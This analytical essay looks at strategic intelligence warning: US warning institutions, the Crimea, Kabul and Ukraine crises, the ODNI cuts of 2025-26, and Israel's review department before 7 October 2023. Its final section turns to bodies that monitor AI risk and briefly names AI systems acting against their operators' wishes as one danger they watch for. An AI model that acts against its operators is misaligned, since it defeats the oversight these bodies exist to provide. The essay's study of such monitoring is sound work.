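The Department of Defense directive *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), last amended in August 2020, requires military intelligence to warn national and defence leaders accurately and early enough to give them "the widest range of options." The network's remit is nearly as broad as that of the abolished warning officer. According to a notice by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013), it covers political and economic instability, failing states and any other emerging challenge to American interests, as well as military attack.

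The network's authority is much narrower. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, told FedScoop that he presumed information from the CIA and the director's office would go into the network, but that neither was responsible for defining the Pentagon's warning procedures or for passing warnings around the department. Likewise, a Pentagon directive gives military officers no power over analysts at the CIA or the State Department.

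The network uses watch conditions, which are grades that show everyone in a command how worried its intelligence staff are about a particular threat, such as a North Korean attack on the South. The staff compare incoming reports with a list of indicators, much as the Watch Committee did, and recommend changing the grade when the signs become serious enough. In Korea, lower numbers mean greater danger.

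Raising the watch condition is meant to increase monitoring, and commanders can assign more reconnaissance aircraft and put more analysts on shift. It does not move troops by itself, because a separate scale, the defence readiness condition (DEFCON), covers how ready the forces are to fight. In May 2009 North Korea tested a nuclear device and declared that the 1953 armistice no longer bound it. The American and South Korean command raised its watch condition to the second highest level but left DEFCON unchanged, and no war followed.

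Keeping the two scales separate makes an unconfirmed alarm much less disruptive. A command that has only flown extra reconnaissance has less to regret than Israel had after its alert in the spring of 1973, so it can respond to weaker evidence. But extra collection will turn up more indicators even if the enemy is doing nothing new. An increase in indicators after the grade goes up is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same increase would have been before.

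The scale also places no obligation on policymakers. A higher watch condition requires intelligence staff to work harder, but does not require the White House to consider sanctions or send an envoy.

### The forecasters and the regional officers

The National Intelligence Council had published its *Global Trends* reports since 1997. The Strategic Futures Group, which came to write them, had no daily deadlines, so it was the closest thing in the director's office to the research staff that the 2005 commission had wanted. The reports looked too far ahead for strategic warning in the usual sense. Weinbaum and colleagues considered them valuable but thought it extremely difficult to describe such distant developments in a way that would convince leaders to act now. An edition published during the 2010s added a five-year forecast, which was more relevant to policymakers in office than the twenty-year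 one.

The council also tried to restore some of what it had lost in 2011. By 2018 it was experimenting with new papers to alert policymakers to possible crises and testing whether some of its officers needed a special warning adviser. It had also taken over a prediction market from the agencies' research fund. The market could have provided the record of forecasts that Manosevitz wanted, at least for the questions it covered.

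Weinbaum and colleagues saw the advisers as a return to an earlier idea in a different form, but they were less impressed by the attention warning received from intelligence leaders. The director's 2014 National Intelligence Strategy named "anticipatory intelligence" as one of three basic missions, and mentioned warning only in defining that phrase. The agencies' formal standards for analysis did not mention the warning mission. This fits the fear that analysts would not prioritize a duty they all shared, although analysts can do warning well even when the director neglects it in his strategy papers.

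### Crimea, Kabul and Ukraine

Three crises tested the arrangement. In February 2014, Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula where Russia already had a naval base. In August 2021, the Taliban, which the United States had fought for twenty years, took the Afghan capital, Kabul, as American forces left. On 24 February 2022, Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

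| | Crimea, 2014 | Kabul, 2021 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agencies warned of | Disputed | The government could fall within months | A large invasion was likely |
| Notice before the event | Probably days | About two months, but with too late a date | Nearly four months |
| Response before the event | Little | The withdrawal continued, with troops ready to evacuate Americans | Public warnings, diplomacy and some weapons |
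| Main response afterwards | Sanctions, and Russia's suspension from the G8 | An airlift of more than 120,000 people | Much heavier sanctions and military aid |

Intelligence officials and policymakers disagree about whether there was a useful warning about Crimea. Weinbaum and colleagues report that parts of the intelligence agencies claimed to have given one, and some officials complained that policymakers had ignored it. Some policymakers answered that such warnings came too late to guide action, or that the available actions were not feasible.

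Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych on 22 February, and the troops seized Crimea's parliament only five days later. Russian President Vladimir Putin later said he had decided to take Crimea during the night after Yanukovych's removal. If that is true, he had no firm intention to detect before then. A warning staff could still have pointed out months earlier that Russia might take Crimea if it lost its ally in Kyiv, and that its troops in Crimea could do so without a visible build-up.

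U.S. intelligence agencies warned that the Afghan government could collapse, but it fell sooner than they estimated. According to press reports, they judged in June 2021 that it might fall within six months of the American withdrawal. By the second week of August, some officials estimated that Kabul would fall in 30 to 90 days. It fell on August 15. The United States had planned for an evacuation, but not for one with the Taliban already in the city.

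President Biden had also decided in April to withdraw, so a stronger warning could have made a difference only by changing his policy or, more realistically, by speeding up the departure of Afghans who had worked with the Americans. But an early evacuation might have hastened the collapse by showing that Washington expected it. That risk was a reason to delay, and an intelligence office could not have weighed it on its own.

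By contrast, the agencies forecast both the timing and the possible forms of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief. The CIA director took the warning to Moscow in person in early November 2021. The agencies were wrong about what would happen next, since many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. But the strategic warning was accurate and early, and it came from a system that had not had a central warning office for ten years.

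The American warning about Russia's second build-up near Ukraine also followed an unconfirmed alarm. In the spring of 2021 Russia had massed troops there, and American newspapers reported that the US European Command had raised its watch level to "potential imminent crisis", the highest. Russia then announced that the troops would return to their bases. The sequence resembles Israel's in 1973, but American analysts took the second build-up more seriously than the first. This is evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among the people closest to the intelligence.

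The effect may have been stronger abroad. Several European governments doubted until the last days that Putin would invade, and some of their officials later mentioned the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Others thought an invasion would be irrational, as Israeli analysts had thought of an Egyptian attack. The earlier alarms were therefore at most part of the reason for the doubt.

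The Cipher Brief complains that the strongest sanctions and most of the weapons came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The Biden administration argued at the time that sanctions could deter Putin only while they were still a threat. That is a fair reason for delaying sanctions but a poor one for delaying weapons, which could have helped Ukraine whether or not they deterred Russia.

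The Cipher Brief article offers a company as proof that people can act on a warning. Its author ran the company's intelligence team at the time. The team predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours, and the company moved its staff in the region beforehand. The company's decision was much easier than the one governments faced. It only had to get its people out of the way, and an unnecessary evacuation would have meant some expense and inconvenience, whereas governments were trying to stop the war without provoking it.

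### Why the cases do not settle the argument

The United States accurately warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine without a central warning office, so accurate warning does not require one. Abolishing the office may still have done harm, because it might have made a difference in harder cases. Russia assembled well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine over several months, in view of commercial satellites. Crimea and Afghanistan were harder because the Crimean operation used forces that were largely in place, and the Afghan collapse depended on whether thousands of soldiers would go on fighting. Equally good analysis of all three cases could therefore have succeeded only on Ukraine.

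Comparing these years with the period before 2011 would also do little to show the effect of having a central office. Charles Allen's warning about Kuwait failed to persuade the president's team in 1990, while the warning about Ukraine persuaded a later president even though there was no warning officer. How receptive policymakers were and how good the evidence was differed between the two cases as much as the organisation did.

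There are also far too few crises to test whether a central office improves warning. If a central office raised the share of crises with good warning from 50 to 70 per cent, a large improvement, a standard statistical test would need about 93 crises under each system to have a four in five chance of detecting it. At the rate Grabo counted, a dozen in twenty years, each system would have to run for about 155 years.

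Chan's objection to studies of surprise also applies to these three cases, because each ended in an event. Nobody has published a count of the alarms American agencies raised between 2011 and 2026 that no event followed. Without that count, even a perfect record on these three crises could come from a system that warned of everything.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) still had most of the parts that had shared the work of warning. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) lists the National Intelligence Council, the staff of the president's daily brief, and five centers, which covered terrorism, counterintelligence, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, foreign influence, and cyber threats.

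Tulsi Gabbard, who became director in February 2025, announced a reorganisation that August. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group and moving the core work of three centers (proliferation, foreign influence and cyber threats) into the council and another division. The stated reason was that parts of the council already watched the same threats. She also moved the council to ODNI's main campus.

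Sources differed on the size of the planned cut. The fact sheet gave a reduction of nearly 50 per cent, while ODNI's news release (2025) gave more than 40 per cent. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported a fall from almost 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300 after the reorganisation, a cut of about 35 per cent.

Gabbard's office claimed that the forecasters had neglected their purpose and that the draft *Global Trends* report for 2025 broke professional standards. It also objected that the draft had a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities." Gabbard did not accuse the forecasters of raising false alarms. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave the New York Times another explanation, saying they thought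 the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

Outsiders who have not seen the draft cannot judge its standards. But a conflict with the president's priorities is a bad reason to close a forecasting staff, because part of the staff's job is to warn leaders about threats they have not prioritized. In QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, defended the series by noting that earlier editions had foreseen possible global pandemics and greater migration. This is weaker support than it seems, because a series that describes many possible developments every few years will include some that happen, as will a prolific red cell.

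The cuts of 2026 reached the regional officers. Gabbard left in June, and President Trump made Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, acting director. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* quotes a source who claimed these employees had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, also reported that roughly 50 people were removed and that a deputy director was among those leaving.

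The total soon grew to about 200 people in some six weeks, according to data that the administration gave Congress in July, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The data also showed that ODNI was little more than half the size it had been at the start of Trump's term. The National Counterterrorism Center was largely unaffected. The National Intelligence Council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and ODNI put the council's head on leave. Under the model adopted in 2011, these officers were responsible for warning of crises in their regions.

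Pulte announced a fourth round of layoffs on 26 July. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* also reports that Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees. Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for director, would not promise to restore the three centers.

Banco and Landay (2026) report in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA, the council's main contributor, stopped co-writing council assessments in 2025 during a dispute with Gabbard's office. Their sources said that production had slowed and that no council assessment had focused on the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. ODNI replied that output was close to "historic trendlines," and the CIA said it participated fully. In the version of the article on Drudge Retort, *US Intelligence Sharing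 Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official said that the CIA had resumed co-writing some assessments in recent months.

Two former officials and a serving one also told Banco and Landay that some analysts were avoiding assessments that conflicted with the White House's views because they feared retaliation. This would damage warning more than losing any one office. An analyst who expects punishment for an unwelcome judgment has a reason to keep quiet even if the judgment proves right, and the every-analyst model has no separate staff to raise the matter instead.

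Clayton took office in August and reversed some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he wanted to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. He also closed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in early November he was asking some former staff to come back, mainly people on loan whom ODNI had returned to their own agencies. A US official told Banco and Landay that Clayton recognised the council's value.

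By December 2026, the United States had a smaller council that was trying to recover, no Strategic Futures Group and no central warning officer. The Pentagon's network had changed least on paper. In August, *DoW Issuances*, the list of directives the Pentagon publishes under its new name, the Department of War, still included the 2013 directive. The network had therefore kept its legal basis, but the list does not show how many people worked in it.

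After a week of disruption to flights, banks and Microsoft services, Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the failures were unconnected and came from maintenance. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked the same day for a "dedicated red team" to challenge that assumption and report by 1 December. Clayton may well have been right. The law of 2004 already required a process for alternative analysis, but Schumer evidently did not think he could rely on it.

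### A warning office in the White House

The small White House office that Clarke and Eddy proposed would bring analysts closer to the president. It would have added little on Ukraine, where the president already believed the warning. On Crimea, its staff might have helped by asking in 2013 what Russia would do if Yanukovych fell. On Afghanistan, they would have had to tell the president that his own decision was going wrong, while working in the White House and knowing he could dismiss them.

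The same dependence puts the unit at risk during a quiet period. The Congressional Research Service lists nine directors and acting directors of ODNI between 2005 and 2024, and Gabbard, Pulte and Clayton bring the total to twelve, so the post has changed hands about every two years. If each new director has only a one in ten chance of closing a particular unit, the unit's chance of surviving eleven changes is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent. If the attack it exists to foresee comes once in 50 years, it must survive about 25 changes, and its chance of doing so is about 7 per cent.

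Presidents change less often than directors, but each brings a new staff and has more freedom to arrange it. Congress could make the office harder to close by creating it by law, but that would not fully protect it. Congress had also written the Foreign Malign Influence Center into law before Gabbard dispersed its work.

The Cipher Brief's *The Future of U.S. Intelligence* makes a less ambitious proposal to expand the agencies' existing open-source staffs into a center that would use public data and AI to spot anomalies and alert watch centers around the world. The center would probably survive quiet years because analysts would use its data every day. It would not help a leader who has already been warned but has not decided what to do, and it might add to the noise that Wohlstetter described.

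### Joint teams and a named owner

Proctor's theory of warning suggests forming teams of intelligence officers and the people who would make or prepare the decision. He considers the relationship between intelligence and policy critical to warning. He also separates monitoring a known threat, which should inform decisions to carry out existing plans, from the wider search for new threats.

A joint team could connect the plans to the indicators in advance. Suppose its members agree in January that the government will send an envoy if a neighbouring state recalls its reservists, and move air defences if field hospitals appear near the border. When the neighbour recalls its reservists in June, nobody has to first argue about how policy should respond, because the officials in the team have already accepted that the recall justifies sending an envoy. Sending one does little harm if the neighbour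 is only holding an exercise.

Such a team is less vulnerable to unconfirmed alarms than a warning office, because it can spend quiet years revising and rehearsing plans. It is still likely to decay, because after several years without a crisis busy senior officials will send deputies, who will later send their own. The team would still meet, but those attending could no longer commit the government to anything. Betts's prediction that reforms decay therefore applies even if nobody decides to close the team.

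The Cipher Brief article of June 2026 goes further and asks for one official, named by title, who must turn warnings into preventive action and be judged on it. The author, who spent nearly three decades in intelligence, thinks the gap arises because the analyst's job ends with the warning and the policymaker's starts only when there is a decision to make. He also wants leaders to rehearse their responses and to protect subordinates who act sensibly on a warning that does not come true.

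That protection matters more than the title. An official who acts unnecessarily takes the blame alone, while many people share the blame for a disaster. Suppose a warning has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the official acts and no threat was coming, he takes 5 units of blame. If he waits and the threat was real, he and three colleagues split 8 units equally.

| Arrangement | Expected blame for acting | Expected blame for waiting |
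|---|---|---|
| Four officials share responsibility | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| One named owner | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| One named owner, with half the blame for unnecessary action | 1.75 | 2.4 |

Naming an official as owner makes waiting four times as bad for him, but waiting is still his better option. He acts only when his superiors also reduce the penalty for being wrong. The figures are invented, and conscientious officials care about more than blame, but the example shows why the article's proposals would work better together than separately.

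Warnings of war are less likely to be right than this. With the 7.4 per cent chance from the earlier example of rare attacks, even the protected owner expects 2.3 units of blame for acting and 0.6 for waiting. After a few alarms in years without an attack, he may ask for more evidence each time, and his superiors may tire of defending him. Judging him on results would make this worse, because a successful response prevents the event that would have shown it was needed. His superiors could instead judge him on how quickly he brought each warning to a decision and how well he ran the rehearsals, both of which they can observe in a quiet year.

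## 1974–2026: Israel's devil's advocate unit before and after 7 October 2023

Israel's devil's advocate unit has lasted longer than the Watch Committee or the post of warning officer. Military intelligence (AMAN) created it in 1974, after the Yom Kippur War, and it was still operating when Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed almost 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The month before, the head of the unit had argued in two papers that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but there is no public sign that anyone acted on them.

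### What the Agranat Commission changed

In 1973 the government relied on a single organisation, AMAN's research staff, to judge whether war was coming. The Agranat Commission thought this dependence on one assessment was dangerous, and wanted the intelligence staffs of the army's regional commands, and researchers in the Mossad and the foreign ministry, to present their own assessments. Israel adopted the recommendation, according to *The Perfect Storm*, a Hebrew essay on the failure of 2023 by Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired brigadier general who once headed AMAN's research division.

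He describes three other safeguards that AMAN introduced. The first required anyone who disagreed with AMAN's assessment to write a paper called a "different opinion" and make it generally known. It followed from the case of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command whose warnings before the war had gone unheeded. The second was a list of enemy actions that would require a warning even if analysts had another explanation for them, as they had in 1973. The third was a daily meeting on warning.

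The remaining safeguard was a review department. According to the magazine Al Majalla, its job is to check and contradict the assessments of other branches. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning "the opposite is likely".

Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, described the department's staff as experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking, and thought analysts respected them. Their memos went directly to AMAN's director and all the major decision-makers. Kuperwasser had recently led those analysts, so his account is useful evidence that not everyone whose work the department criticized resented it, though a former manager may overestimate how well his staff took criticism.

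### Building the opposite case

*The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew history of the department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, draws on internal AMAN documents. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from INSS, an Israeli security institute, lists four ways for the department to work: devil's advocacy, a "shadow" approach, alternative thinking and peer review. All four require the reviewer to set aside the existing assessment.

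A devil's advocate can often use the same facts as the analysts. In late 2022, for example, the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that Hamas no longer even considered responding to Israeli strikes in Gaza, and credited Israel's measured use of force. A devil's advocate could have accepted that Hamas was holding back but argued that it was saving its strength for something larger. He would then have looked for facts that fitted one explanation better than the other. Hamas was regularly practising attacks on models of Israeli outposts and villages, which was more likely if it hoped to carry out such an attack than if it had given up fighting.

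The reviewer first has to find a claim to attack, which is hard because, according to the book, analysts often write too vaguely or mix several arguments together. Suppose a paper concludes that Hamas mainly wants quiet but that escalation is possible. The analysts who wrote it can claim to have been right whether or not war follows. A reviewer who makes them say how likely escalation is has done something useful, even if he never persuades them that it is coming.

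The history similarly judges the department by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretation, not by whether its own predictions come true. This standard is fair for everyday analysis but less satisfactory for a unit that AMAN created to prevent another surprise attack.

### Fifty years of declining weight

The book divides the department's history into four periods, with repeated rises and falls. The department's effectiveness depended heavily on how much AMAN's director trusted its head. Its criticism strained relations with the research division, and a reviewer whom analysts avoided might not hear about an argument until it was over. The book therefore recommends a mix of confrontation and discussion.

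Former senior members of the department contributed accounts of four cases: Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah's unexpected use of a cruise missile in 2006, the discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria, and the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010. At least two of these were surprises, so the accounts show the department's limits as well as its work. There is little public evidence that any of its papers reversed an AMAN assessment. Attempts to create similar bodies in the Mossad, in the domestic security service (Shin Bet) and across all the agencies failed.

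Tamir Hayman, who directed AMAN from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department a civilian body, although reports on 2023 still describe its head as an officer. By the day of the attack it had two officers, who could review only the research division's work, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, which relays an Army Radio report. Yet in 2022 AMAN had given an award to the people who wrote the department's history, and AMAN's director wrote the book's introduction.

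Kuperwasser's main explanation for the decline is that readers knew the department's papers did not necessarily express its own opinion. The experiments on assigned dissent point to the same weakness, and there is also a logical reason for it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of war next month. If the department would have written a paper predicting war in any case, he learns nothing from the paper's existence, and only its argument can change his mind. Suppose instead that the department writes such papers only when it is worried, which happens in 60 per cent of the months before a war and 6 per cent of other months. The paper's existence alone would then raise his estimate to about 17 per cent.

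Because wars are rare, a unit that is obliged to disagree will also issue unconfirmed warnings in most years, however well it argues. Nobody has published a count of the department's earlier warnings, so it is impossible to say how much a cry-wolf effect reduced its influence. The department could avoid part of the problem by marking the papers whose conclusions it believes.

War warning was losing importance throughout AMAN. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eiran argue in *How Did War Warning Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?* that AMAN had stopped organising its work around it. In 2015 Herzi Halevi, then AMAN's director, said that intelligence in wartime had moved from classic warning to supporting the forces. Kuperwasser adds that the course for intelligence officers dropped strategic warning, which had been its focus about a decade earlier. As far as he knows, the lists of indicators and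 the daily warning meeting had fallen out of use long before 2023.

### The papers of September 2023

The public account of what the department wrote comes from a letter dated 3 December 2023 by its head, whose name is not public. Israel's Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises it. He issued papers on 21 and 26 September, 16 and 11 days before the attack. He also made his case at AMAN's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September, and again the next day at a weekly discussion in front of AMAN's director. He wrote that the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government.

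He challenged the assessment that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. His "central claim was that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation with Israel" because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

The passages quoted from the letter do not give a date or mention a mass crossing of the border. A few days of rocket fire would have matched their wording. The papers therefore warned of a confrontation with Hamas in general, not of the attack that followed.

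The officer had an obvious interest in recording that he had been right. The Cipher Brief also reports that he wrote two assessments that September about a change in Hamas's outlook, but this may not be independent confirmation. Kuperwasser, however, writes that it is not known whether the department disagreed with the analysts about Hamas's intention to act from Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. The army could settle the question by publishing the papers.

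If the letter is accurate, the head of the department had more access and independence than most American warning officers. He could contradict AMAN in writing, send his papers to ministers and argue for them in front of the director. But he lacked staff and had no sign that his readers would respond.

### Warnings from other people

Several other people gave warnings in 2023, and accounts of the failure sometimes run them together with the department's.

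| Who warned | When | What they warned of | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAN's leaders | March to July | Enemies saw Israel as weakened by internal division | The prime minister |
| A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 | Before the attack | Hamas's preparations to attack | A small circle |
| Soldiers watching the Gaza border | The preceding weeks and months | Unusual activity near the fence | Mostly the Gaza Division |
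| Gaza Division intelligence | 19 September | A large raid, with at least 200 hostages | Others inside the army |
| The review department | 21 to 27 September | A confrontation with Hamas soon | Senior military and political leaders |

AMAN sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters, two of them from Brigadier General Amit Saar, the head of the research division. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph describes them in *Between Two Failures*, a comparison of 1973 and 2023. The letters warned that conflict within Israel over the government's attempt to reduce the courts' powers was weakening the country's ability to deter enemies. They did not lead AMAN to change its judgment of Hamas. Kuperwasser notes that they did not include Gaza among the places from which an attack might come. He counts them as a mistaken warning because they concentrated on Iran and Hezbollah, and Hezbollah was not planning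 a large war then.

The people with more specific information were lower in rank. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, obtained Hamas's plan for an invasion more than a year before the attack. In 2022, analysts wrote a report on the plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Major General Shlomi Binder, who then led the army's operations division, never received a briefing on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

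A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V, warned that Hamas was preparing to attack, but she sent her warnings to only a few people. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) discusses them as part of a wider pattern of stifled dissent. Kuperwasser thinks that a formal "different opinion" would have reached senior officers and obliged them to reply, but nobody in AMAN issued one before the attack. The procedure relied on a junior person being willing to contradict the whole organisation in public.

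JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan* describes a Gaza Division memo of 19 September that was also far more concrete than anything known from the review department. Two days later, the department began telling national leaders that Hamas would soon fight. Anyone who read the two papers together would have seen why Hamas might attack and how. The department could review only the research division's work, so it had no authority to examine warnings from the Gaza Division or Unit 8200.

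Bar-Joseph cites conflicting evidence on the border observers, most of them young women doing military service. Some accounts suggest that the division's intelligence officers belittled their reports, while others suggest that the division noted the reports but that they were lost on the way to higher headquarters. The remedy depends on which is right, since a faster reporting system would not help if officers had already decided not to believe the observers.

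### Why the papers changed nothing

There is strong evidence that the department had become a routine part of the system. It had two officers, and its readers expected it to disagree. More revealingly, Kuperwasser recounts that about two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, who led Southern Command, asked AMAN to review its assessment of Hamas. AMAN gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in the research division, who found no reason to change the view that Hamas did not want escalation. The section was in effect reviewing its own judgment, although AMAN had a department for such reviews and its head was already arguing against that view.

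Finkelman's request also complicates the claim that leaders were unreceptive, because at least one senior commander had doubts and asked for a second opinion. It is not known whether the department's papers prompted him. Most of his colleagues and superiors showed much less doubt. In September 2022 AMAN's director, Major General Aharon Haliva, predicted at least five years of quiet in Gaza. A Hoover Institution policy brief attributes the failure to mistaken ideas that both elected and unelected officials had held for more than a decade. Bar-Joseph argues that Netanyahu wanted Hamas to remain in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority. If so, a paper claiming that Hamas was about to fight challenged that policy as well as an intelligence assessment. Ben-Zur (2026), in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, asks whether the prime minister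 fulfilled his own responsibility to oversee intelligence.

There is no evidence that Netanyahu or his ministers read the papers, so it is unclear whether they rejected the argument or never considered it. Even a receptive minister would have struggled to act on a warning that gave no time or method. He could at least have asked what Hamas was capable of, and might then have learned of the invasion plan. Saar later said that he could not have changed AMAN's conception of Hamas in a single night, whatever information arrived before the attack, but a paper had come 16 days earlier, when there was still time to begin changing it.

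The remaining explanation, that the department shared the common assumptions, does not fit the account of its head, who attacked the most important one. He may still have shared the belief that Hamas could do only limited damage. His quoted reasons are about diplomacy and Palestinian politics, not Hamas's forces or the plan in AMAN's files.

Shared assumptions explain much better why the commission's other remedy failed. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza: the intelligence staffs of the Gaza Division and Southern Command, AMAN's research division, and two parts of the Shin Bet. The Mossad also assessed Hamas's intentions, judging in a paper quoted in JNS's *Two weeks before Oct. 7, Mossad said Hamas deterred* that the group's leaders were clearly "not interested in a military confrontation with Israel at the present time".

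Competition helps only if the competitors make different mistakes. If five bodies each have an even chance of seeing a danger and work independently, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they use the same reports and reason in the same way, they will all miss it half the time, and their agreement will make leaders more confident. Kuperwasser believes that the Israeli bodies worked from similar information with similar methods. When he urged decision-makers in the summer of 2023 to adopt a strategy of demilitarising Gaza, they told him that every professional was convinced that Hamas was deterred. He was promoting his own proposal, but the reply shows how agreement between agencies can discourage further questions. It also supports Chan's doubt that a plural system would remove the causes of surprise.

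The department's loss of standing is therefore the best-supported explanation for why it failed to change AMAN's assessment. The evidence is too limited to show whether the political leaders were unreceptive to the paper or did not read it.

### The reforms and what they assume

The army published findings from its own investigations in February 2025. By then AMAN had begun to enlarge the review department and extend its authority to every AMAN unit. According to All Israel News, AMAN was also raising the department head's rank to brigadier general, which would give him the same rank as the officer in charge of research. These changes are based on the assumption that the department had the right function but too little power.

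The wider authority is probably the most valuable change, because it would let the department compare a warning from Unit 8200 with the research division's assessment. The higher rank might make it harder for AMAN to bypass the department when a commander asks for a review. Even with both changes, readers may discount a person whose job is to disagree, and the department's authority still does not cover the Shin Bet.

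Other reforms rest on the diagnosis that AMAN did not know enough. AMAN had no agents of its own in Gaza before the war, so it is recruiting more human sources. It is also reviving a unit that studied public sources. Bar-Joseph supports this diagnosis, since he sees 1973 mainly as a failure of judgment but 2023 as a serious failure of collection as well. Kuperwasser argues that information was not the main problem, because AMAN already had the plan and many signs that Hamas was practising it. Both can be right, because an agent might have revealed the date of the attack, but AMAN did not need one to treat the plan as a real possibility. The review department could have helped only with assessing the plan.

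AMAN has also ordered more teaching of Arabic and Islam, including for technical staff. JNS quoted a senior officer as admitting that "we have not been good enough in the fields of culture, language and Islam". Israel National News reported that the border observers would become part of the intelligence system. The training is based on the assumption that analysts misunderstood Hamas, and the change for the observers on the assumption that useful reports did not reach the right people.

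By July 2026 the most visible reforms concerned combat. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army had doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion, attached collection specialists to combat brigades and set up forward intelligence centres. These changes help forces already fighting, and better intelligence in a border battalion could improve tactical warning, but they would do little to help a government decide whether a quiet enemy is about to attack. *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that intelligence officials accepted this point and thought new technology would not be enough without humility and a willingness to listen to junior soldiers.

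Dozens of their subordinates in the intelligence reserves, including lieutenant colonels, complained in a letter to the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, that AMAN was still silencing dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. The signatories are not a representative sample, but their complaint is consistent with *The Vanishing Voice*, a study of AMAN's organisational culture in which Shapira warns against aggression towards people with unusual opinions.

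The army has meanwhile tried to decide which individuals to blame. An expert panel examined 25 of the army's investigations and rejected five, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding top brass accountable*. The chief of staff then summoned several senior officers, including Binder, who by then was directing AMAN and leading its reforms. The dispute continued in October 2026, when the Gaza Division's former intelligence officer filed objections to the army's finding that he was personally to blame, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026).

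If punishing officers makes their successors readier to warn, most of AMAN could come to think an attack is likely, and the review department would then have to argue that it is not. Israel also needs someone to make that argument, but after 2023 an officer who writes that Hamas or Hezbollah wants quiet will take a considerable personal risk, even if his job is to contradict AMAN.

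## 2023–2026: what the record implies for monitoring AI risk

Since 2023, governments and companies have set up several bodies to look for dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers include people using AI to break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. Most of these bodies have other duties, but all must warn of threats that may not appear for years, so they are likely to face some of the difficulties that military warning units had.

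Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a warning unit for AI risk. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a task force that had received an initial £100 million in government funding. Its scientists test advanced AI models, often before release, for abilities such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It publishes findings under its own name, which gives it some independence. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release.

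The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It started with much less money, since Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It also relies on agreements with developers.

The International AI Safety Report is more like a National Intelligence Estimate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts who review research on what AI can do and what risks it creates. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps experts from many countries agree on a text. It is therefore also open to David Gompert's complaint about the Yugoslav estimate, that it described a danger without offering an acceptable course of action.

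AI developers do some of this work themselves. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards.

### The Super Intelligence Force

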